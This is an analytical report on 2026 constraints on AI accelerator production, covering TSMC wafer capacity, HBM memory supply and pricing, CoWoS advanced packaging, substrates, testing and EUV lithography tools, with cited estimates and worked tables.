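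The number of fabs under construction is also unusual. SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports around 20 at once, compared with four or five normally. Some of these fabs are for packaging, and several will not produce anything before 2028. The article also reports that Goldman Sachs expects TSMC to spend $85 billion in 2027, while UBS expects $90 billion.

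### Where could more wafers come from?

Converting existing lines is the fastest way to add capacity. TSMC is adapting 5 nm tools in Taiwan for 3 nm production and sharing work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. It can do this without waiting for new cleanroom (dust-free) space, which Chiam and colleagues identify as the main constraint on expansion over the next two years. TSMC has not said how many wafers the conversions will add.

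Blackwell needs 5 nm-class lines, so when TSMC switches one from Blackwell to Rubin, AI companies get newer chips but not more wafers. They gain wafers only when the converted line was serving other customers. TSMC's 5 nm sales were roughly flat at about $13 billion a quarter while their share of revenue fell from 36% to 28% in two quarters. Most of that decline came from growth at 3 nm and 2 nm, so it isn't evidence of rapid conversion of 5 nm lines.

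New fabs will add more, but later. These are the dates TSMC gave in October, according to NOWnews, except for the third Arizona fab, where 周 gives an estimate:

| Site | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | under way, with further phases being added |
| Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | third quarter of 2027 |
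| Tainan, a further fab | 3 nm | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Arizona, third fab | not specified | 2028 at the earliest |

Construction of TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete in April 2026, according to TrendForce, but volume production is due at least 15 months later because TSMC still has to install and test the tools. Turning a finished wafer into accelerators then takes another ten weeks or more. The fab will therefore contribute few AI chips before 2028, even if it opens on time.

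TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes chips on a 4 nm process, in the same family as the process used for Blackwell. Plans beyond the third fab are much less definite. In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona investment, for a total of $265 billion. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, said the added money would probably pay for at least four more fabs, including packaging plants, but gave no schedule. CNAS reported that customers had already claimed all the capacity of the fourth Arizona fab, although construction had not begun. TSMC is also considering a site in Texas and has discussed working with Terafab, Elon Musk's chip manufacturing project, on the condition that TSMC runs any fab.

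Samsung and Intel, the other two companies with leading-edge fabs, have little capacity to offer by comparison. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 85–95% of the world's leading-edge capacity, which would leave everyone else combined with the equivalent of 5–18% of TSMC's. Samsung and Intel also need some of that for their own products.

Samsung has made more visible progress with AI customers than Intel. It has won work on Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which Tesla is also developing with TSMC, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, according to Chiam and colleagues. Intel's main advantage is US government backing. Neither company's AI wafer volumes are public, so one can say only that each company's contribution through 2027 is likely to be small.

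Wei argues that switching foundries takes about five years, since a customer has to learn the technology, build test chips, and wait for capacity. He has an interest in discouraging customers from switching, and his figure includes time to develop a process and build a fab, so a customer that chose a process already in production could move faster. If switching took the two to three years that IFP gives for planning advanced-node capacity, a design started at Samsung or Intel in 2026 would reach volume production in 2028 or 2029.

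Samsung and Intel could help sooner by making non-AI chips that TSMC makes now. Intel, for example, buys 3 nm wafers from TSMC for its Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors. If Intel made their successors in its own fabs, TSMC could sell those wafers to AI companies, and no AI designer would have to trust a new supplier. But Chiam and colleagues expect all non-AI products to use only 14% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2027, which would limit the gain.

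## How does memory limit AI chip production?

In late 2025, four AI chip designers were buying nearly all of the world's HBM. HBM is stacked DRAM, and its three manufacturers make far more ordinary DRAM than HBM, so in principle they could switch more wafers to HBM. But a gigabyte of HBM uses as much wafer area as three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, and by 2026 ordinary DRAM was scarce too.

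### How manufacturers build an HBM stack

The DRAM dies in HBM store data the same way as those in a laptop, but they also need vertical connections. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into the wafer and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), wires that run through each die. It then grinds down the back of the wafer until the silicon is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick and the vias reach the surface.

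A base die at the bottom of the stack passes signals and power between the memory and the accelerator. The manufacturer places the thinned DRAM dies on top, usually eight or twelve, and connects their vias with tiny solder bumps. Filler between the dies holds the stack together and helps carry heat away.

One bad layer can ruin a whole memory stack, so small failure rates compound as layers are added. Manufacturers don't publish these rates, but if each layer has a 98% chance of bonding properly, about 78% of twelve-layer stacks will work (0.98¹²), compared with about 85% of eight-layer stacks.

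HBM4 doubles the number of data connections per stack to 2,048. Micron says its version moves more than 2 terabytes a second (AllMind, *MU Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025).

### How HBM displaces other memory

HBM dies hold less data per square millimetre than ordinary DRAM because they need room for the vias and the very wide interface. Thinning and stacking then destroy some of the dies. If HBM needs twice the area per gigabyte, for example, and only two-thirds as many dies survive production, it uses three times as many wafers for the same amount of memory.

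CNAS puts the actual ratio between three and four. A Micron executive cited by S&P Global (2026) puts it above three and says it is rising with each generation. Samsung expects the ratio to keep rising because its next two generations will have larger dies and more metal wiring steps, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

Suppose a manufacturer has 100 wafers, and one wafer of ordinary DRAM counts as one unit of memory. At a ratio of three to one, its output would be:

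| Wafers used for HBM | Ordinary DRAM | HBM | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 |
| 30 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 13.3 | 73.3 |

Moving ten wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which raises HBM's share from 20 wafers to 30, increases HBM output by half but cuts ordinary DRAM output by 12.5%. If each unit of HBM took four wafers to make, those ten wafers would add only 2.5 units.

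The 288 GB of memory in one B300 displaces 860 to 1,150 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 54 to 72 laptops with 16 GB each. The B300 also uses much more wafer area for memory than for logic. If each of its 96 memory dies measures 11 by 11 mm, about 500 fit on a wafer. A million B300s would then need about 190,000 DRAM wafers, compared with about 33,000 logic wafers, not counting losses for either.

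Worldwide DRAM revenue rose almost fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while bits shipped rose by only 4%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in TecnoAndroid's *CXMT scende al 9% nelle DRAM, Samsung accelera sulla produzione* (2026). The move to HBM and a lack of new fabs are probably two of the reasons shipments grew so little.

Manufacturers have also shifted capacity from flash storage to DRAM and HBM, as 聯合新聞網's *集邦：第3季全球前五大NAND品牌營收季增25.2% Kioxia重回第三名* (2026) reports. Smaller Taiwanese companies have gained because the big three have moved away from older types of DRAM. Nanya's revenue, for example, rose 60% in a single quarter, according to TrendForce data in 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026).

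### Why not switch more wafers to HBM?

If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, it has to sell for three times as much to earn the same revenue per wafer. That has become harder. The average price of all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 was about €1.70 per gigabit, or €13.60 per gigabyte, according to TecnoAndroid. Epoch AI assumed $14–17 per gigabyte for HBM in 2025. A wafer of HBM sold at 2025 prices would have earned roughly a third as much as an average DRAM wafer.

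HBM prices adjust slowly because buyers negotiate them in advance. Micron, for instance, had allocated all of its 2026 HBM by the end of 2025, before much of the rise in DRAM prices. In June 2026, South Korean media reported that SK Hynix was slowing its conversion of lines to HBM4 and moving capacity towards ordinary DRAM (Chiang, 2026, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*).

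Micron's new contracts set sharply higher prices for most of its 2027 HBM, which narrows the gap in gross margin with ordinary DRAM (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会*). SK Hynix also expects the price gap between the two to narrow in 2027. AI chip designers can therefore get more HBM by paying more for it, much as they outbid phone makers for logic wafers.

But AI companies would partly be bidding against themselves, because their servers also need ordinary DRAM. AI agents increase that need because they rely more on conventional processors. CNAS reports that AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, so AI buyers could not double their use even by taking all the remaining supply.

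### How much memory does each accelerator need?

Nvidia doubled the memory on its accelerators between the H200 and the B300, but Rubin, its main 2026 chip, has no more than the B300:

| Accelerator | Memory | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | HBM3E |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | HBM3E |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | HBM3E |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | HBM4 |
| AMD MI400 series | 432 GB | HBM4 |

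The Rubin figure assumes eight stacks of twelve 3 GB dies, and the AMD figure is the company's announced specification. Rubin would still use more of the wafer supply than the B300 if HBM4 needs more wafer area per gigabyte, as Micron expects.

According to Epoch AI, the four designers' component spending rose by roughly $30 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase. By late 2025, HBM made up nearly two-thirds of component costs.

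Designers can also respond to a shortage by using less memory in each accelerator. Media reports in October 2026 claimed that Nvidia would replace some of its twelve-layer HBM4 stacks with eight-layer ones. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), SK Hynix did not name the customer on its earnings call but said that buyers short of HBM were using fewer layers per stack to get more stacks, and so more accelerators, from the same amount of memory.

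With eight-layer stacks, a Rubin GPU would need 64 memory dies instead of 96 and would have 192 GB of memory instead of 288 GB. The same number of memory dies would supply 50% more GPUs, as long as Nvidia could also get 50% more logic dies, base dies and packaging. The next generation of memory, HBM4E, could recover most of the lost capacity. If its dies hold 4 GB each, an eight-layer stack would hold 32 GB, compared with 36 GB for a twelve-layer stack of today's dies.

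This is better evidence of a memory shortage than long order books, because a designer that removes memory makes its product worse.

### Supply in late 2026

The table compares the three HBM manufacturers. The HBM shares come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) and add up to 101% because of rounding. The DRAM shares are Counterpoint's, from The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). The other rows summarise what each company told investors in September or October.

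| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | 29% | 38% | 21% |
| Sold in advance | DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029 | all 2027 HBM | over 75% of 2027 output |
| Outlook | shortage through 2030 | still tight in 2028 | no end in sight |

SK Hynix's long-term agreements cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (SK hynix, 2026). Its claim to be "effectively sold out" also counts volumes still under negotiation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). SK Hynix also says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, but some of them may be asking for more than they need, as some of TSMC's customers may be.

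Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose from 21% to 33% in one quarter, mostly at SK Hynix's expense. To sell HBM4 for Rubin, a manufacturer has to show that its stacks work reliably with the chip. Nvidia certified all three suppliers in June 2026, according to *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda, 2026), which cites early estimates that SK Hynix would supply 60–70% of Rubin's HBM4 and Samsung 20–30%.

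Samsung may nevertheless have sold as much HBM4 as SK Hynix in the third quarter. Samsung says HBM4 made up 60% of its HBM revenue and that its share of the HBM market had caught up with its share of the DRAM market, about 38%. Samsung's HBM4 would then account for about 23% of all HBM revenue. SK Hynix was still selling more HBM3E than HBM4, so even if it had half of the HBM market, its HBM4 would account for less than 25%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Rubin estimates, since companies other than Nvidia buy HBM4 too.

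techsoda argues that certification, not capacity, has become the real bottleneck. Certification does decide which manufacturer gets the orders, and a manufacturer that fails can't supply that chip. But all three have now passed and are still turning away demand, so capacity looks like the tighter limit on total supply.

DRAM prices are still rising, though more slowly. SK Hynix's average price rose by nearly 30% in the third quarter. TrendForce forecasts that fourth-quarter contract prices will rise 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for all DRAM including HBM. Price growth is slowing partly because long-term contracts cap prices on about half of all purchases, and partly because PC and phone makers can't afford much more.

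New memory capacity will arrive gradually. SK Hynix plans to have its M15X fab, which will mainly make HBM4, running at full capacity by the end of 2026 and the first phase of its Yongin site fully operating in 2027. Another SK Hynix plant, costing $13 billion, will not start until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026). Micron has raised its construction budget, but most of the increase is for cleanrooms that will be ready in late 2028 or later, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). Samsung has increased its 2026 chip investment by 62%, to 76.8 trillion won (about $57 billion), but that includes its foundry business as well as memory.

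New fabs also add less memory than they used to. Manufacturers once got much of their growth by fitting more data onto each wafer, but CNAS notes that density improvements have stalled over the past decade. SK Hynix told investors who feared a glut that more fabs don't automatically increase supply when a growing share of output is HBM.

### Why memory makers are cautious

Memory has a long history of shortages followed by gluts. One company's ordinary DRAM is much like another's, so buyers choose largely on price. During a shortage, prices rise and every manufacturer has a reason to build new fabs. These open years later, often at about the same time, and supply overshoots demand. By then most of a fab's cost has been spent, so its owner keeps producing as long as the price covers running costs, which prolongs the glut.

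These cycles bankrupted many manufacturers. According to CNAS, the industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and has three main ones today. The current shortage began in the last downturn, when the survivors were losing money on memory and cut their investment in 2023 and 2024. Fabs started then would have been opening around now.

The survivors also profit from scarcity. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026, and rapid expansion would put that at risk. It plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for 2026, while Inc. Russia (2026) puts its spending on expansion at $30 billion or more. These figures make SK Hynix look more cautious than it is, because part of the payout comes from a one-off gain on its stake in Kioxia, a Japanese flash memory maker, and cleanrooms take time to build even with more money. Manufacturers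 that hold back can also lose business to rivals such as CXMT, a Chinese company that already has 9% of the DRAM market.

Long-term contracts are meant to make expansion safer. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 large customers, typically for five years, with deposits and an agreed price range. Micron's 26 agreements commit customers to pay even if they don't take the memory. These agreements represent about $150 billion of future sales, backed by $32 billion of financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. Samsung wants contracts to cover 60–70% of its capacity by 2030. According to Epoch AI, some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and EUV machines.

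*SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that such contracts are replacing the boom-and-bust pattern, at least for now. They shift some of the risk to buyers, but Micron's $32 billion covers only about a fifth of the contracted sales, and customers would press to renegotiate the rest in a severe downturn. Investors also worry that AI spending might slow, which kept SK Hynix's shares almost 50% below their mid-2026 peak even after its record results.

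The manufacturers' forecasts warrant similar caution, since a company negotiating five-year contracts benefits if its customers expect a long shortage. A shortage through 2027 is likely because few new fabs can open before then. Whether it lasts until 2030 depends mostly on demand. SK Hynix expects the market for AI data-centre infrastructure to grow by 40% a year until 2030, which would nearly quadruple it in four years. If growth is much slower, the cleanrooms due from late 2028 could lead to another glut.

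### Base dies and foundry capacity

Until HBM4, manufacturers generally made base dies on their own DRAM processes. HBM4's faster and wider interface needs better transistors, so they have moved to logic processes:

| Manufacturer | HBM4 base die | HBM4E base die |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | own foundry, 4 nm | not specified |
| SK Hynix | TSMC, reportedly 12 nm | not specified |
| Micron | own logic process | TSMC, with custom versions as advanced as 3 nm |

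Samsung and Micron both plan to start volume production of HBM4E in 2027. Borecraft's *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E* is the source for Micron's plans.

Memory therefore now competes with logic for foundry capacity, but so far it uses little of it. At about 500 base dies per wafer, the 10 million stacks needed for a million eight-stack accelerators would take about 20,000 wafers before yield losses. Even if 5 million accelerators a year used 3 nm base dies, they would need about 100,000 wafers, compared with the 1.5 million a year that TSMC was producing at 3 nm in late 2025.

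The effect could be larger at Samsung, which expects demand for its processes at 8 nm and below to exceed capacity. If it does, each 4 nm wafer Samsung uses for base dies is one it cannot sell to foundry customers. Every stack needs a base die regardless of its number of layers, so replacing twelve-layer stacks with eight-layer ones takes 50% more base dies for the same number of DRAM dies.

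## Is advanced packaging still a bottleneck?

Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's CoWoS capacity has grown three- to fourfold since the end of 2024, by most estimates. But packaging was still scarce in November 2026 because packages are getting larger and server processors now compete for the same lines. Memory and 3 nm wafers were also scarce.

### From interposer to finished package

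CoWoS production starts with a wafer of interposers. GlobalFoundries will supply some of these interposers from 2028. A full silicon interposer can be more than three times the reticle limit, so the lithography machine has to print it in sections that join precisely.

In the next step, chip-on-wafer, TSMC bonds the logic dies and HBM stacks to the interposer wafer through thousands of tiny solder bumps, fills the gaps beneath them and moulds resin around them. It then grinds down the back of the wafer to expose the vertical connections and cuts the wafer into modules.

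In the wafer-on-substrate step, a packaging company solders each module to its substrate and adds a lid. The name is misleading, since the wafer has already been cut up by then. The finished package then goes for testing. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) reports that ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and Amkor have long done wafer-on-substrate work under licence from TSMC, while TSMC has kept most of the chip-on-wafer work in-house.

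TSMC's CoWoS-S uses a full silicon interposer, and CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges. TSMC also offers CoWoS-R, whose interposer is made of copper wiring in layers of polymer, without silicon. This wiring is coarser, so CoWoS-R suits chips that need fewer connections between dies.

Demand is concentrated in CoWoS-L. The research arm of DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, expects 54.6% of the high-end cloud accelerators shipped worldwide in 2027 to use it, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain mainstream through 2028, I-Connect007 reports.

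TSMC has little left to gain from better yields. TrendForce's *ASE's SPIL Breaks Ground on Nearly TWD 100B Plant in Douliu* (2026) reports that Jun He, the TSMC vice president in charge of packaging, said CoWoS yields exceeded 98% for several AI products. At 98%, TSMC would start 1.02 million packages to finish a million, compared with 1.25 million at the 80% assumed earlier for the B200. The 98% is TSMC's own figure, though, and may not include failures during later assembly.

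### Why larger packages use up capacity

The 54 mm square assumed earlier for the B200 is about 3.6 times the reticle limit. TSMC's largest current packages are 5.5 times the limit, and the company is developing versions that are 9 and 14 times the limit.

If the reticle limit is 820 mm² and each package is square, the number that fit within a wafer's usable 294 mm diameter falls quickly:

| Package size | Length of side | Packages per wafer | Share of usable area filled |
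|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times the reticle limit | 54 mm | 16 | 69% |
| 5.5 times | 67 mm | 9 | 60% |
| 9 times | 86 mm | 5 | 54% |
| 14 times | 107 mm | 3 | 51% |

A package 5.5 times the reticle limit has about 1.5 times the area of the B200's, but making the same number of packages takes almost 1.8 times as many wafers, because larger squares leave more unused space around the wafer's edge. These are geometric estimates, not TSMC's figures.

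DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027 allows a rough check. DIGITIMES expects shipments of 26 million high-end accelerators, of which TSMC will package 85.8%, and demand for 2.165 million TSMC CoWoS wafers. That comes to about ten accelerators per wafer. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since some of those wafers will carry server processors, but it is likely to be well below 16.

Growth in CoWoS wafer capacity therefore overstates growth in the number of accelerators. It doesn't necessarily overstate growth in computing power, because a larger package usually has room for more logic.

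### How much capacity does TSMC have?

TSMC publishes growth rates for CoWoS but no capacity figure. In October 2024, it said capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025, according to TechPowerUp. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reports supply-chain estimates of a little over 30,000 wafers per month (wpm) in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025. Together, the growth rate and the 2024 estimate imply roughly 15,000 wpm at the end of 2023. Epoch AI instead estimates 39,000 wpm at the end of 2024 and 66,000 at the end of 2025.

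Most estimates for the end of 2026 are around 130,000 wafers per month, which would be nearly nine times the capacity three years earlier. This fits well with Jun He's statement that capacity has nearly doubled every year for three years.

Estimates for later years differ more. The table also includes figures from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* and TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). All are in wafers per month and cover only TSMC.

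| Published in 2026 | Source | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | TrendForce | 120,000–140,000 | | |
| July | 东方财富网 | over 130,000 | at least 200,000, possibly 240,000–260,000 | |
| August | TrendForce | 140,000 | 220,000 | |
| September | AsiaAI.FYI | about 130,000 | | 260,000 |
| October | Tom's Hardware | over 106,000 | 227,000 | |
| October | Asianet Newsable | over 130,000 | 200,000 | |

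The outlier for 2026 is 106,000. It could be an average for the year, since capacity that rose steadily from 70,000 to 140,000 would average 105,000. But then the 227,000 for 2027 should also be an average, and it is higher than most estimates for the end of that year. Equipment makers say TSMC originally aimed for 110,000 by December 2026 and raised the target to over 130,000 during the year, so a low figure may be out of date.

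The estimates also aren't independent. Nearly all come from Taiwanese newspapers that cite investors or equipment suppliers, and other outlets then repeat them. Six similar numbers may come from only two or three original sources.

The investors behind TrendForce's June figures expected packaging companies other than TSMC to provide another 50,000–60,000 wafers a month, for an industry total of nearly 200,000. The estimate for outside companies looks too high if it means complete CoWoS-type packaging. DIGITIMES expects ASE (including SPIL) and Amkor to package 466,000 such wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026, which implies about 85,000 in 2026, or 7,000 a month. The investors' estimate may include lines that do only the wafer-on-substrate step, or capacity that was not yet in use.

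TSMC's official forecast is consistent with the 2027 estimates but doesn't show which is right. In May 2026, the company said CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At exactly 80% annual growth, a capacity of 200,000 wafers per month in 2027 implies about 10,600 in 2022, which is plausible.

TSMC's spending offers little more evidence because its 2026 budget groups packaging with testing, mask making and other items. Together they get 10–20% of the budget, or $6–13 billion. When an analyst asked in July for a separate packaging figure, Wei said that TSMC moves money between wafer fabrication and packaging depending on which tools are in short supply.

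### Is the shortage easing?

In June, TrendForce reported investor forecasts that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would narrow from around 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026. TrendForce's own analysts expected the severe shortage to start easing by 2027. In August, TrendForce reported another estimate of about 20% for the 2026 gap. If that is an average for the year, it could still be consistent with a gap of 10% at the end of the year.

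Wei was more pessimistic in July. Asked about competition from Intel, he said TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". This is fairly strong evidence, since he was admitting that TSMC could not fully serve its customers. He had some reason to play down the threat from Intel, but could have done that without describing a shortage.

Reports from later in the year also suggest that packaging was a bottleneck. Chen found CoWoS still in short supply in September. In October, Taiwanese media reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by 10–20%, which TSMC has not confirmed. TSMC was reportedly also considering increases of 5–10% for advanced wafers in 2027, so packaging prices would probably rise faster than wafer prices. Packaging being scarcer than wafers could explain the difference, although higher equipment costs could also explain part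 of the increase.

TSMC sounded more confident on its October earnings call. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that demand for CoWoS remained strong and that TSMC would ensure customers had enough, Focus Taiwan reports. Wei also hinted that TSMC would help customers who chose Intel's packaging but couldn't get enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. TSMC would struggle to do that without some spare capacity by 2027 or 2028.

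In early November, Reuters still described packaging as a critical bottleneck after interviewing more than a dozen executives and analysts (*As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive*, carried by NDTV). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Reuters in October that "we do need more capacity overall". An unnamed industry executive said Nvidia was providing billions of dollars to expand CoWoS capacity at SPIL. If that is true, it is better evidence of a bottleneck than a large order, because Nvidia would be committing its own money to lines that will take time to build.

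The packaging bottleneck eased in late 2025, when AI designers' share of CoWoS capacity fell to 84%, but this didn't last. Demand now also comes from server processors and a wider range of custom AI chips.

The shortage probably doesn't affect all designers equally. Nvidia has reportedly reserved 800,000–850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's total. At 16 packages per wafer, that would be about 13 million GPUs. Giving each GPU 288 GB of HBM at the 2025 price of $15 per gigabyte would cost about $57 billion, while the entire HBM market was worth $35 billion in 2025. Some of the wafers will carry other chips, so this overstates the number of GPUs. Even so, Nvidia seems likely to run out of memory before packaging.

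This would also explain why Nvidia reportedly plans to use shorter HBM stacks, which only helps if it has packaging for the extra GPUs. Google, Amazon and AMD have smaller allocations from TSMC and plan to use other packaging suppliers for some of their chips.

A rough comparison suggests that supply will nearly catch up with demand in 2027. DIGITIMES forecasts average demand of 180,000 wafers per month. If capacity grows steadily from 130,000–140,000 at the end of 2026 to 200,000–220,000 a year later, it will average 165,000–180,000, so demand would exceed supply by at most 9%. But DIGITIMES assumes that TSMC's lines will be full and that some orders will go elsewhere, so its figure for TSMC may leave out demand that TSMC can't meet.

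### Packaging outside TSMC

Several alternatives are due by 2029, but most will contribute little before 2027:

| Alternative | Planned use | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| ASE, SPIL and Amkor | AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera server processors | 2027 |
| Intel EMIB-M | some of Amazon's Trainium3 chips | first half of 2027 |
| Powertech panels | some Venice processors | second half of 2027 |
| Intel EMIB-T | Google's TPU v9 | first half of 2028 |
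| TSMC panels (CoPoS) | Nvidia's Feynman GPUs | 2028–2029 |

The last row comes from TrendForce and the others from DIGITIMES's research.

Outsourcing to ASE and Amkor is the quickest option because they already do part of the work. South Korean media reported in August that TSMC had decided to outsource much more of the chip-on-wafer step. Some chip designers also want to send finished TSMC wafers directly to ASE or SPIL, which would do all of the packaging. AMD has backed this arrangement, and ASE and SPIL are building their own chip-on-wafer lines for it.

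Equipment suppliers quoted by TrendForce in early 2026 expected ASE's CoWoS capacity to more than triple, to 20,000–25,000 wafers per month, by the end of the year. DIGITIMES expects 45,000 at ASE and 20,000 at Amkor by the end of 2027. Their combined capacity would then be roughly 30% of TSMC's. In August 2026, SPIL began building a nearly NT$100 billion plant in Douliu, Taiwan, but the first phase won't open until 2028.

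So far, TSMC has mostly outsourced the packaging of simpler products. That still helps AI chip production, because each server processor that ASE or Amkor packages leaves room on TSMC's lines for an accelerator.

Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) places small silicon bridges inside the substrate, so it needs no interposer. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) says this could make EMIB cheaper than CoWoS if yields are similar. Wei has conceded that rivals' costs are competitive under some conditions. Intel expects packages using EMIB-T, a version with vertical connections through the bridges, to exceed 8 times the reticle limit in 2026 and 12 times by 2028.

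Intel may already be packaging some accelerators. In trade data, analysts found that about $1.3 billion of HBM had been shipped to Malaysia, where they believe only Intel can attach it to chips at scale. At $15 per gigabyte, that would be enough for about 300,000 B300s. However, the analysts are inferring Intel's role from these shipments, and the buyer and final product are unknown.

Panel-level packaging replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, which wastes less space on large packages. For example, a 310 mm square panel has 36% more area than a 300 mm wafer but could hold 16 packages of 5.5 times the reticle limit, compared with 9 on the wafer. At 14 times the limit, the gain is smaller, from 3 packages to 4, so panel size matters a lot.

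Panels are harder to process, partly because they warp. Manufacturers are considering glass for panels and substrates, but it can develop tiny cracks, as TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) notes. TSMC plans pilot production on panels for mid-2027. Powertech, a Taiwanese packaging company, plans to invest $400 million in a joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore, where production could start in 2028. Microsoft's head of Azure hardware sees the advantage of panels for large chips, but the company hasn't decided whether to adopt them.

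### Substrates and testing

A packaging line also stops if it runs out of substrates, which are made of layers of copper wiring separated by an insulating film called ABF (Ajinomoto build-up film). Larger packages need larger substrates, so fewer fit on each production panel and a single defect wastes more material.

EMIB-T makes the substrate even harder to make, because the supplier has to embed the silicon bridges in it. Unimicron, one of the main suppliers, is aiming for an initial yield of only about 50%, while Intel's own packaging yield is reportedly close to 90%. Intel can reject faulty substrates before attaching expensive dies, so low yields mainly waste substrate capacity. EMIB therefore relieves the shortage of CoWoS lines but strains substrate supply. Unimicron is expanding its ABF capacity and aims to start mass-producing EMIB-T substrates in 2027.

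The core of a substrate contains woven glass cloth, which keeps it stiff. Large AI packages need T-glass, a type that expands very little when heated, because a substrate that expands more than the silicon above it can warp and break the solder joints. Most T-glass comes from one Japanese company, Nittobo. A shortage there would hold up both CoWoS and EMIB, and extra ABF capacity would not help.

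Companies test the logic dies before packaging, because one bad die can ruin a package full of expensive memory, and test the finished package afterward. Zeng (2026), of the market researcher IDC, reports that more of the die testing has gone to ASE because TSMC is short of capacity, and expects final testing to follow.

Wei said in July that testers were in short supply and that TSMC was having to spend more on them. Rubin will probably make the shortage worse. According to Tom's Hardware, it could take up to seven times as long to test as Hopper, or about twice as long as Blackwell.

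## How far do chipmaking tools limit expansion?

Every wafer, memory stack and package in an accelerator passes through machines from a small group of equipment makers, and several of these companies can't keep up with orders.

A chipmaker's installed tools determine how much it can produce today, while deliveries of new tools determine how fast it can expand. Suppose a fab has 40 lithography scanners and receives ten more each year. If deliveries stopped, this year's output would barely change, but the fab would lose next year's 25% growth. A tool with a single supplier is therefore a strong chokepoint even when the current bottleneck is something else, such as memory.

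### What an EUV scanner does

A scanner prints the pattern for one layer of a chip. It shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and projects a shrunken image onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. It repeats this across the wafer, then loads the next one. ASML's *Strategic report* gives the standard formula for the smallest feature a scanner can print:

*smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA*

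The smallest feature a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA, where k₁ depends on the process and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. Immersion DUV scanners use 193 nm light with an NA of up to 1.35, so wavelength ÷ NA is about 143 nm. Standard EUV scanners use 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 41 nm. At the same k₁, EUV can therefore print features about three and a half times smaller. Chipmakers can print finer patterns with DUV by splitting a layer into several exposures, as SMIC reportedly did at 7 nm, but this requires more masks and process steps.

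Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser hits droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second and turns them into a glowing plasma.

ASML has no competitor in EUV. In immersion DUV it competes with Nikon, which had 9% of the market in Lin's data from around 2021. A rival would need many years to catch up in EUV. ASML introduced its current EUV platform in 2013 but did not ship the first machine for high-volume manufacturing until 2018. It started work on the next type, high-NA, more than ten years ago, and chipmakers are only now starting to use it in production. A rival would also have to replace ASML's suppliers, above all Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, which makes the optics.

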